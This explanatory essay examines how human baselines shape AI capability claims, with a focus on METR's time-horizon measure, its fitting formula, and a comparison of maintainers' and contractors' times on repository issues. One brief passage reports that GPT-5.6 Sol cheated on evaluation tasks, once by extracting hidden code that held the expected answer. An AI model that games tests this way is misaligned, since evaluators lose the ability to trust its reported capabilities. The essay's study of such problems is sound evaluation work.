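# Comparing AI with people new to the task: how capability evaluations can overstate what AI can do

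## What a human baseline is and why the choice of humans matters

A human baseline is people's measured or estimated performance on a task, which evaluators compare with an AI system's performance on the same task. Baseliners are the people evaluators recruit to set the baseline. Human baselines appear throughout capability evaluation, the testing that AI developers, outside researchers and governments do to try to find out what an AI system can do. Terms like "human-level", "expert-level" and "superhuman" get whatever meaning they have from these baselines.

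A raw score means little by itself. If an AI system answers 60% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, an outsider can't tell whether the questions are easy enough for a schoolchild or too hard for most professors. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a 2025 position paper, therefore treats baselines as vital for users and policymakers as well as researchers. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) also stops being useful once the best systems get nearly everything right, and a score on its replacement isn't comparable with a score on the old one. Partly for this reason, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which let them put systems from 2019 and 2025 on one graph.

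Baselines mostly take one of three forms. In the simplest, people and the AI system answer the same questions, and evaluators compare their percentage scores. In the second, evaluators measure the size of a task by the hours people need to finish it, then ask how big a task the AI system can manage. The AI system's own speed is a separate matter, and it may finish a task that takes people ten hours in twenty minutes. In the third, evaluators give both sides a fixed budget and compare the quality of their results. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, takes this third form, with at least two human experts attempting each task under the same limits on time and computing power.

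Researchers have to decide which people to recruit for a human baseline. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe that the reference humans in AI research are often those who are "easy to get", such as graduate students, collaborators and crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs through a website). A claim that an AI performs at human level therefore depends on which people were recruited as well as on the AI itself.

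### Skill and context

Baseliners are often new to the task, which can mean two things. They may lack skill in the field, or they may have the skill but lack context, meaning knowledge of the particular project, including its history, its quirks, and where things are and why.

Suppose water is coming through a ceiling in an old apartment building. A passer-by who has never held a pipe wrench is a novice, a person without training or experience in the field. A plumber who has never set foot in the building is a low-context professional. She will fix the leak, but first she has to find the stopcock, work out which pipes run where, and discover that some earlier repair doesn't match the plans. The plumber who has looked after the building for fifteen years is a high-context expert and goes straight to the joint that gave trouble last time. (A tenant of thirty years has the fourth combination,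 context without skill. He can point to the right wall and can't solder.)

Novices mostly fail, and a few extra hours won't help them much, while professionals who lack only context mostly succeed but work slowly. A lack of skill will therefore probably distort comparisons of scores, and a lack of context will probably distort comparisons of time, although the split may not be so clean.

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) ask researchers to decide both how much expertise in the domain their participants should have and how much experience with the particular task. The word "newcomer" can blur this distinction because it covers people who lack either one. METR, the research organisation where Kwa and colleagues did their work, recruits baseliners who are skilled professionals rather than beginners, but who lack context. In *Task-Completion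 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

Tasks differ in how much context helps. Samuel Albanie, in a comment on METR's paper, calls a task low-context if prior onboarding would help a person little, and high-context if it would help a lot. A newcomer and an insider should finish a self-contained puzzle in about the same time, but the newcomer will take longer to repair a large, untidy program. Albanie also points out that an AI system usually starts without the emails, chat threads and old bug reports from which human staff learn a project, and he reasonably expects it to do a good deal better once it has them. Because AI systems usually lack this context, evaluators like to compare them with people who lack it too. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the people tested typical of those who do the work for a living.

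Calling people experts also doesn't establish that they are skilled. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and language models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in the English language got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local student annotators. The likely explanation is that the recruitment website's wording did not make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. Still, an AI system that scored 75% would have beaten the self-described experts and lost to the students.

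### What it means to overstate a result

A claim about AI can be overstated even when the measurement behind it is correct. Evaluators compare an AI system with one group of people, and then the evaluators, a press office or a reader may treat the result as a comparison with people who are better at the task. Suppose the AI system scores *a*, the people in the test score *m*, and the people whom the claim names or suggests would score *n*. When *n* > *m*, the claim that *a* > *n* doesn't follow from the test's finding that *a* > *m*.

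Suppose an AI system scores 60 on a biology test, while novices score 40 and specialists score 80. The system outperforms people without biology training, but saying "The AI outperforms humans" could lead readers to think of biologists, who outscore it by 20 points. If the system had scored 90, it would have outperformed both groups, but evaluators who had tested only novices could not have known that. A claim about humans in general is overstated when only novices were tested, even if it turns out to be true, because its truth also depends on how specialists would have scored.

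When a human baseline measures how long a task takes, the result depends on which humans were timed. Suppose a repair takes a newcomer ten hours and an insider one hour, and an AI system can do it. "The AI can do a ten-hour task" is correct if the hours are the newcomer's. A manager who takes it to mean ten hours of work for her own team of insiders overestimates the task's length by a factor of ten. The choice of humans also affects claims about speed. If the AI system takes half an hour, it is twenty times as fast as the newcomer but twice as fast as the insider.

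Readers often assume a stronger human baseline than the one a study used, even when nobody has described one. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, looks at a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with physicians' answers on the discussion site Reddit. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. When Collins read the answers, the physicians' averaged 52 words, and some were a single curt line, while the chatbot's averaged 211. A reader who hears that a chatbot outdid doctors probably imagines doctors who were trying harder than that. But Collins doesn't count this against the AI system. Actual doctors have off days and short tempers, and if the practical question is what patients get now, unimpressive humans may be the right baseline.

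Whether a program appears better or worse than humans can depend on which human it is compared with. This happened with ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, with five guesses allowed per picture. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky and colleagues (2014) had people take the same test as the programs. An annotator who had practised on 500 images got 5.1% of the pictures wrong, while GoogLeNet, that year's winning program, got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. Another annotator, who had practised on 100 images, got 12.0% wrong, against GoogLeNet's 5.8% on that annotator's pictures. GoogLeNet was thus somewhat worse than the first annotator but about twice as good as the second. The next year, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published case of a program surpassing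 humans on the test, using the first annotator's 5.1% as the human error rate.

The mistakes people made on ImageNet fit the two headings above well. He and colleagues list two main types: trouble telling similar things apart, and not realising that a class was among the options. Telling similar things apart takes skill, and much of it involved dogs. According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), leaving out the dog classes alone brings the best human labeller's error below 1.3%. Not knowing the list of classes is a lack of context, which practice on the test's own images reduces. The human level would presumably have been different if it had been set by a dog breeder with a week to study the list.

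Newcomers are the right people to measure for some questions. If the worry is that a chatbot might help an untrained person do something dangerous, the comparison should be with untrained people. If a company wants to know whether an AI system could replace the people who maintain its software, the comparison has to be with those people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging how close AI is to general human ability against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It would report the percentage of that sample that a system outperforms, which makes clear whom the system was compared with. A system at the 90th percentile of such adults might still be well below the median professional in any given trade.

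A baseline made up only of specialists can understate what AI can do. In the biology example, evaluators might compare the system's 60 with the specialists' 80 and conclude that "AI is still below human level", although most people would score no higher than the system.

### Other choices that move the comparison

Besides choosing the people, evaluators decide what to pay them, what they may use, and how to combine several attempts into one number. The table shows whether each choice usually raises or lowers the baseline, other things being equal.

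| Choice | What it does | The AI system looks |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay, or no reward for correct answers | People make less effort and do worse | Stronger |
| People may not use the tools they have at work | Human scores fall, human times rise | Stronger |
| The AI system may not use tools that people have | The AI result falls | Weaker |
| Mean of all baseliners in place of the best one | The human score falls | Stronger |
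| Majority vote of several people in place of their mean | The human score usually rises | Weaker |
| Failures count as zero in a human score | The human score falls | Stronger |
| Evaluators leave failed attempts out of human times | Human times fall | Weaker |
| Only the people get practice | The human score rises | Weaker |

Pay plausibly affects human scores, but its effect is hard to isolate. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined the human scores behind popular language tests and found that workers on one reading test earned $3.60 an hour. They suggest this as one possible reason for the large gap between people and machines on that test. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on visual puzzles, notes that its averages describe how a paid internet worker typically does at the given rate, and that a different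 rate or a broader group of people might have produced different averages.

Human baselines have been calculated differently even within a single leaderboard. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tests with a human score for each. Declerck and colleagues found that the human score on one test was an average of individuals' scores, while most of the others used a majority vote, so machines were compared with a typical annotator on one test and with a group's combined answers on most others. In chess, the computer was compared with one expert, Garry Kasparov. Another standard is whether any human can solve a problem. *H-ARC* treats this as a more durable standard than the average, and it is much harder for a machine to meet.

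Some choices can skew the human score in either direction. On several SuperGLUE tests, people answered 100 questions while the machines answered the whole set. In the most extreme case, the human score was based on only 3% of the questions. That score would be too high if those questions happened to be easier than the rest, and too low if they were harder.

When a baseline is measured in time, it also depends on how the times are averaged and which attempts are counted. METR (2026) averages its successful human times with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts, and estimates that the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. It also leaves out failed attempts. Counting a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would make the tasks look longer, and the AI systems that complete them more capable. Both choices make AI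 look weaker, but METR's choice of people has the opposite effect, because top engineers would have been faster.

Unequal preparation can also hold an AI system back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions comparisons in which people receive instructions and practice trials while the model receives neither. A model may also fail a test because it can't produce an answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) call for developers to disclose any remaining differences, along with the number of baseliners, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them.

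## METR's time horizon: how human completion times become a capability measure

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed on about half its attempts at tasks that took the people METR timed two hours. The 80% horizon requires a higher success rate and is always shorter. To estimate horizons, METR assembles a set of tasks, times people on them, has the AI system try them repeatedly, and fits a curve to the results. The human times affect the curve, and therefore the horizons and METR's well-known graph of horizons against release dates.

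### The tasks

The first version, by Kwa and colleagues, had 170 tasks in three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 are single steps of one to thirty seconds, which METR needed to measure models released before 2023.

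One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes people about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. In an eight-hour task, people rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics card, aiming to make it 30 times faster.

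Software scores every task. METR tries to put everything a person needs into the instructions, so that nobody has to know an existing code base or an earlier conversation. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Even so, METR said the suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

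### Timing people

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average (more for those on software tasks), and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they have never seen the task before. According to METR, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

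To time its tasks, METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of expertise in each area. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that people picked at random off the street don't do this work in real life, so their times would be a poor measure of how long it takes.

For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only about half (286 of 558) of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR calculates human times from the successful attempts only, a choice that critics dispute.

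When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, which is two hours. The ordinary average would be three hours and twenty minutes.

Some tasks have no measured time. RE-Bench tasks are all rated at eight hours, and METR's researchers estimated the times of 21 HCAST tasks in the original suite. For version 1.1, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks typically have about four human attempts, and that 29% of tasks have an expert's value instead of a measured one. Four attempts isn't many, given how much people's times differ. Rein, for example, thinks a short script to process a small data file might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a more junior person 15 to 30. Witkin objects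 to the sample more strongly in *Against the METR graph*, calling it exceedingly small and biased.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a different worry with Rein. Most people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes. People who can solve an easy differential equation may need about as long, though far fewer people can do it. If METR times only people who can do a task, it will rate these two as about equally hard.

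Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models can solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but they often fail at mundane jobs with several steps. He hopes the remaining time reflects something like the number of actions a task requires, though he admits this is hard to pin down. That seems sensible to measure, but choosing people with the right expertise doesn't remove the effect of context.

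### From repeated attempts to a curve

METR combines each model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on each task, and METR now does six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On HCAST tasks with a graded score, success means reaching the target score that the baseliners were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it means matching the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating. The time an AI system takes doesn't affect the calculation, although METR stops runs that reach a limit.

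METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the human time:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance that the AI system succeeds, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the ratio is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the slope. *p* approaches 1 on much shorter tasks and 0 on much longer ones. A larger *b* makes success fall off more sharply around the horizon. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *b* that best match the system's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones so that no family dominates.

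Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, makes a good worked example. On the original suite, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Putting *p* = 0.8 into the formula gives (t/h)^b = 1/4. With *t* = 27 and *h* = 289, *b* is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 289/27, or about 0.58. The whole curve follows from those two numbers:

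| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The model's predicted success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 4 hours 49 minutes, and is still about one in four for a task that takes a person 30 hours. The curve puts the model's 20% horizon at about 52 hours, but this is an extrapolation, because no task in the original suite was that long.

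A model's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

The Decoder pointed out that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, but Opus 4.5 could still have been more reliable than they were on half-hour tasks. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors at METR explains that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model hasn't got worse at anything. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon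 was about eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues had found a factor of four to six for earlier models. Its success rate on half-hour tasks would show directly whether it had improved on them.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's.

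### Current values and the doubling time

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3, OpenAI's model of April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

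Version 1.1 left the long-run figure at about seven months, but it shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. Some individual horizons moved a lot more. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and an early GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5, while Opus 4.5 went from 289 to 320. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to chance. (In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, so the version 1.1 numbers are no longer exact.)

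The horizons are imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the January note says its author has no idea whether the "true" value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead from GPT-5.2 with a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit.

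By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the model's time horizon at 80% success was about four hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

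*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, presents an enlarged evaluation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in January, but the tasks have changed, so the difference is poor evidence of a slowdown. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some of the new tasks have estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite. A week-long horizon therefore probably rests more on estimates, and less on timed human attempts, than the early horizons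 did.

### Whose hours these are

METR defines a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of an insider's daily work. METR also says its human times "likely overestimate how long a human expert takes to complete these tasks", because the people it timed have much less context than professionals doing equivalent work in their jobs.

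An insider probably has some advantage even on self-contained tasks, where there is no project to know. For example, somebody who spent last month writing graphics-card code for trading programs would probably beat an equally good engineer who hadn't touched such code for two years. The gap could be much wider in an actual job, where the equivalent task would sit inside a project that the insider already knows. METR's hours may therefore be only somewhat too long for its own tasks but far too long for the nearest real work. METR's comparison of contractors with the maintainers of a code repository is evidence about the gap in real work.

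Popular accounts usually drop this qualification. Lee describes Opus 4.6 as able to complete tasks that would take "a human programmer 12 hours". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes tasks that take skilled humans roughly 16 hours. Faisal writes of tasks that would take "a human expert" a full working week. Even Marcus, a critic, describes the graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* as "normed against human software engineers" without mentioning how little those engineers knew about the tasks beforehand. These descriptions aren't exactly false, since the baseliners are skilled and, at least on the programming tasks, are programmers. But a reader will probably picture a programmer working on her own project.

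METR's own wording is partly to blame. The page that likens baseliners to new hires also defines the time horizon in terms of "human expert completion time". The original announcement, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), calls the people "humans with appropriate expertise" and, in the next sentence, "human experts". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls them "human contractors", which describes their position better.

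Other misreadings are about what the hours measure. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, treats the horizon as the time an AI system can keep working before it makes mistakes. METR rejects this reading and says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes AI as "getting twice as good" every seven months. The length of the tasks doubled, but the January note warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, since the remaining failures may take more human work to fix.

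The note also limits the claim to certain kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Marcus's main complaint is that 50% success is a low bar, and the note concedes that some jobs would need a success rate of 98% or more before anyone automated them. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty, and METR's tasks fall far short of that.

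### What a different group of people would change

If METR had timed faster people, the horizon would be proportionally shorter, because the formula contains human time only as the ratio *t*/*h*. If a group of insiders did every task four times as fast, every *t* would shrink to a quarter, and so would the fitted *h*. The slope and the AI system's success rates would stay the same. Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite would be 72 minutes instead of 289, even though the model's capabilities would be the same.

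The doubling time wouldn't change either, provided that the insiders' advantage was the same at every task length. This is largely why METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis of the data, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried.

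Suppose the proviso fails, though, and insiders are twice as fast as newcomers on a one-hour task but eight times as fast on a 16-hour task, because long tasks leave more to learn. A model whose horizon rises from one hour to 16 in newcomers' time has gone through four doublings. In insiders' time its horizon has risen from 30 minutes to two hours, which is only two doublings, so the doubling time would be twice as long. The January note argues that an error of this kind would have little effect on the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. That is less reassuring about the last two years, when the horizon has moved mostly among the long tasks. The note also reports a colleague's concern that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

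An error in METR's human completion times has a limited effect on forecasts if it is a constant factor. Naam says a specialist could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI would reach any given horizon about 23 months later when measured in specialists' time than in METR's. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the delay is about a year.

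## The same repository issues timed with maintainers and with outside contractors

Kwa and colleagues at METR compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took on the same handful of real issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. An issue is a note describing a bug or a change that somebody wants. The maintainers, METR staff who knew the code, resolved the issues as part of their normal work. The contractors, of the kind METR hires as baseliners, attempted the same issues but were new to the code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long.

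### The issues, the scoring and the results

The researchers chose five recent issues that the AI models couldn't have seen in training. They split one into two because it contained unrelated jobs, which made six tasks. The repository appears to hold code for analysing METR's own evaluations. Issue 1 was a crash in one stage of the analysis while saving a graph. Issue 8 was that METR's bootstrapping, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data many times, did not reweight the runs as it should. Issue 11 was to add simple comments to ten Python files.

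Kwa and colleagues didn't restrict their issues to ones that software can score, as many benchmarks do. Maintainers graded every solution by hand, as if a colleague had sent them a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A solution earned 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if they had only nitpicks, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite. The researchers also tried contractors as graders, but their scores correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the maintainers'.

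Three AI agents attempted the issues, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These 2024 models are far behind today's, but their scores are still useful for checking which group's times better predict AI success. Each agent made 5 to 12 attempts at each task, and the table gives its average score.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Time ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
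|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | about 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The headline range of 5 to 18 therefore comes from four ratios. Their geometric mean is about 12.

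### Which group's times match the AI results

Issue 11 took the maintainers less than five minutes, making it one of their quickest. All three models usually completed five-minute tasks in METR's main suite, but no agent completed this issue in about 30 attempts. The contractor, however, needed more than an hour and a half, and these models failed most tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the maintainers' times predict AI performance poorly, while the contractors' times are reasonably consistent with the main results.

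A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. The paper gives 50% horizons of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1, and says that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long. With those numbers, METR's logistic formula predicts a success rate for each human time. These are the averages over the four issues that have times from both groups:

| Agent | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
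|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The contractors' times match the results of all three agents much more closely. But this match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the averages combine very uneven results. o1 scored at least 0.85 on two of the four issues and zero on the other two. If all four had been like the two it did well on, the maintainers' times would have matched its results better. The paper is suitably cautious in describing the AI results as "not inconsistent" with the main curves when task length is based on the contractors' times.

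Contractors and agents also struggled with different things. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the repository, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data and pipelines) and "what is bootstrapping again?" The agents had this knowledge but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. So the time a contractor takes may predict whether an agent succeeds, even if contractors are slow for different reasons than agents fail.

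### Converting a horizon into maintainers' hours

Dividing a horizon in contractors' time by the time ratio, *r*, converts it to maintainers' time. A 16-hour horizon becomes 3.2 hours at a ratio of 5 and 53 minutes at a ratio of 18. AI would need log2(*r*) more doublings to reach 16 hours in maintainers' time. To convert these doublings into a delay, the table uses the long-run doubling time of seven months and the faster four-month trend that Rein mentioned in his AXRP interview.

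| Time ratio | 16-hour horizon in maintainers' time | Doublings lost | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 hours | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 3.2 hours | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 1.6 hours | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 53 minutes | 4.2 | 17 months | 29 months |

This adjustment is bigger than most of the other known uncertainties would require. METR (2026) reports in its March note on modelling assumptions that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would turn 16 hours into a little over 10. The mix of tasks often adds about a factor of two of uncertainty in either direction. METR wrote in its January note that other conventions for human times could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Even the lowest ratio from the repository is larger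 than any of these figures.

Converting contractors' time to maintainers' time affects how to interpret thresholds. Rein said on AXRP that METR would be a lot more concerned at a horizon of 40 hours, because it might then be possible to hand weeks of work to AI systems and speed up AI research. He describes this threshold as a rough heuristic. In maintainers' time, 40 hours is eight hours at a ratio of 5 and a little over two at a ratio of 18. Researchers at an AI company know their own code as maintainers do, so if the ratio held for their work, a 40-hour horizon would represent much less than a week of their own labour.

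The gap is larger for someone who also needs reliability, because a model's 80% horizon is about five times shorter than its 50% horizon. If contractors take 10 times as long as maintainers, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours in contractors' time would have an 80% horizon of around 19 minutes in maintainers' time. Closing this 50-fold gap would take 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

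All these figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that AI systems do as well on repository work as on METR's self-contained tasks whenever contractors need equal time for both. The comparison with o1 and the others weakly supports this. The second, which there is much less reason to believe, is that a ratio measured on jobs of 5 to 20 minutes still holds on jobs that take a contractor two days.

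### How the ratio affects the doubling time

A constant ratio lowers every horizon by the same factor but doesn't change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues show why the growth rate matters more to forecasts than a constant factor like this. Starting from o1's 39-minute horizon and assuming a doubling every 218 days, they extrapolate to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long instead, the delay would be 4.8 years.

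The result changes if the ratio shrinks as tasks get longer. A simple way to write this is

r = k · t^(−a)

where *t* is the contractor's time, *k* is a constant and *a* says how quickly the ratio falls. The maintainer's time is then

t/r = t^(1+a)/k

Each time the horizon doubles in contractors' hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(1+*a*) in maintainers' hours, or 1 + *a* doublings. The doubling time is therefore shorter in maintainers' hours, at 1/(1 + *a*) times the doubling time in contractors' hours.

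For example, let the ratio be 16 for a one-hour task and 4 for a 16-hour task, so that *a* is one half. A model whose horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in contractors' time has gone through four doublings. In maintainers' time its horizon has risen from 3.75 minutes to four hours, which is six doublings in the same period. A doubling time of four months in contractors' hours becomes 2.7 months in maintainers' hours. (If the maintainers' lead grows with task length instead, *a* is negative and the doubling time gets longer.)

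Measuring issues in contractors' hours rather than maintainers' hours makes today's systems look more capable, but because the ratio between the two shrinks as issues get longer, it also makes progress look slower. A reader who applies the ratio of 18 from a five-minute issue to month-long projects and keeps the published doubling time has counted only the first effect, and will forecast a date that is too late.

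Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib. Its human times are annotators' estimates, sorted into broad ranges, of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its own contractors try six of the issues. Four issues in the range below 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, about 8 times METR's working figure of 3.9 minutes for that range. Two issues in the range of one to four hours averaged 132 minutes, 1.1 times the working figure of 120.

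Measured by the annotators' time estimates, horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models released in 2024 on METR's own tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Weak models therefore looked much weaker on SWE-bench Verified and o1 looked slightly stronger, which made the trend steeper. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the annotators' low estimates for easy issues may be the reason. In the formula, halving the doubling time corresponds to an *a* of about 1.

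The fall from 8 to 1.1 is shaky, however. It compares contractors' actual times with other people's guesses about an imagined engineer who had spent only a few hours with the code, far less than a maintainer. The figure of 3.9 minutes also depends on where the shortest time range starts. METR took the geometric mean of each range's two ends, which gives 3.9 if the shortest range starts at one minute. If it started at five minutes, the figure would be 8.7 and the ratio would be under 4 instead of 8, so the decline to 1.1 would be much smaller.

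A power law can't hold forever either, because beyond some task length it would imply that maintainers work more slowly than newcomers, which makes no sense. Once the ratio of their times is close to one, both groups' hours give the same horizon and the same doubling time, so any faster growth measured in maintainers' hours is temporary.

### What four ratios can support

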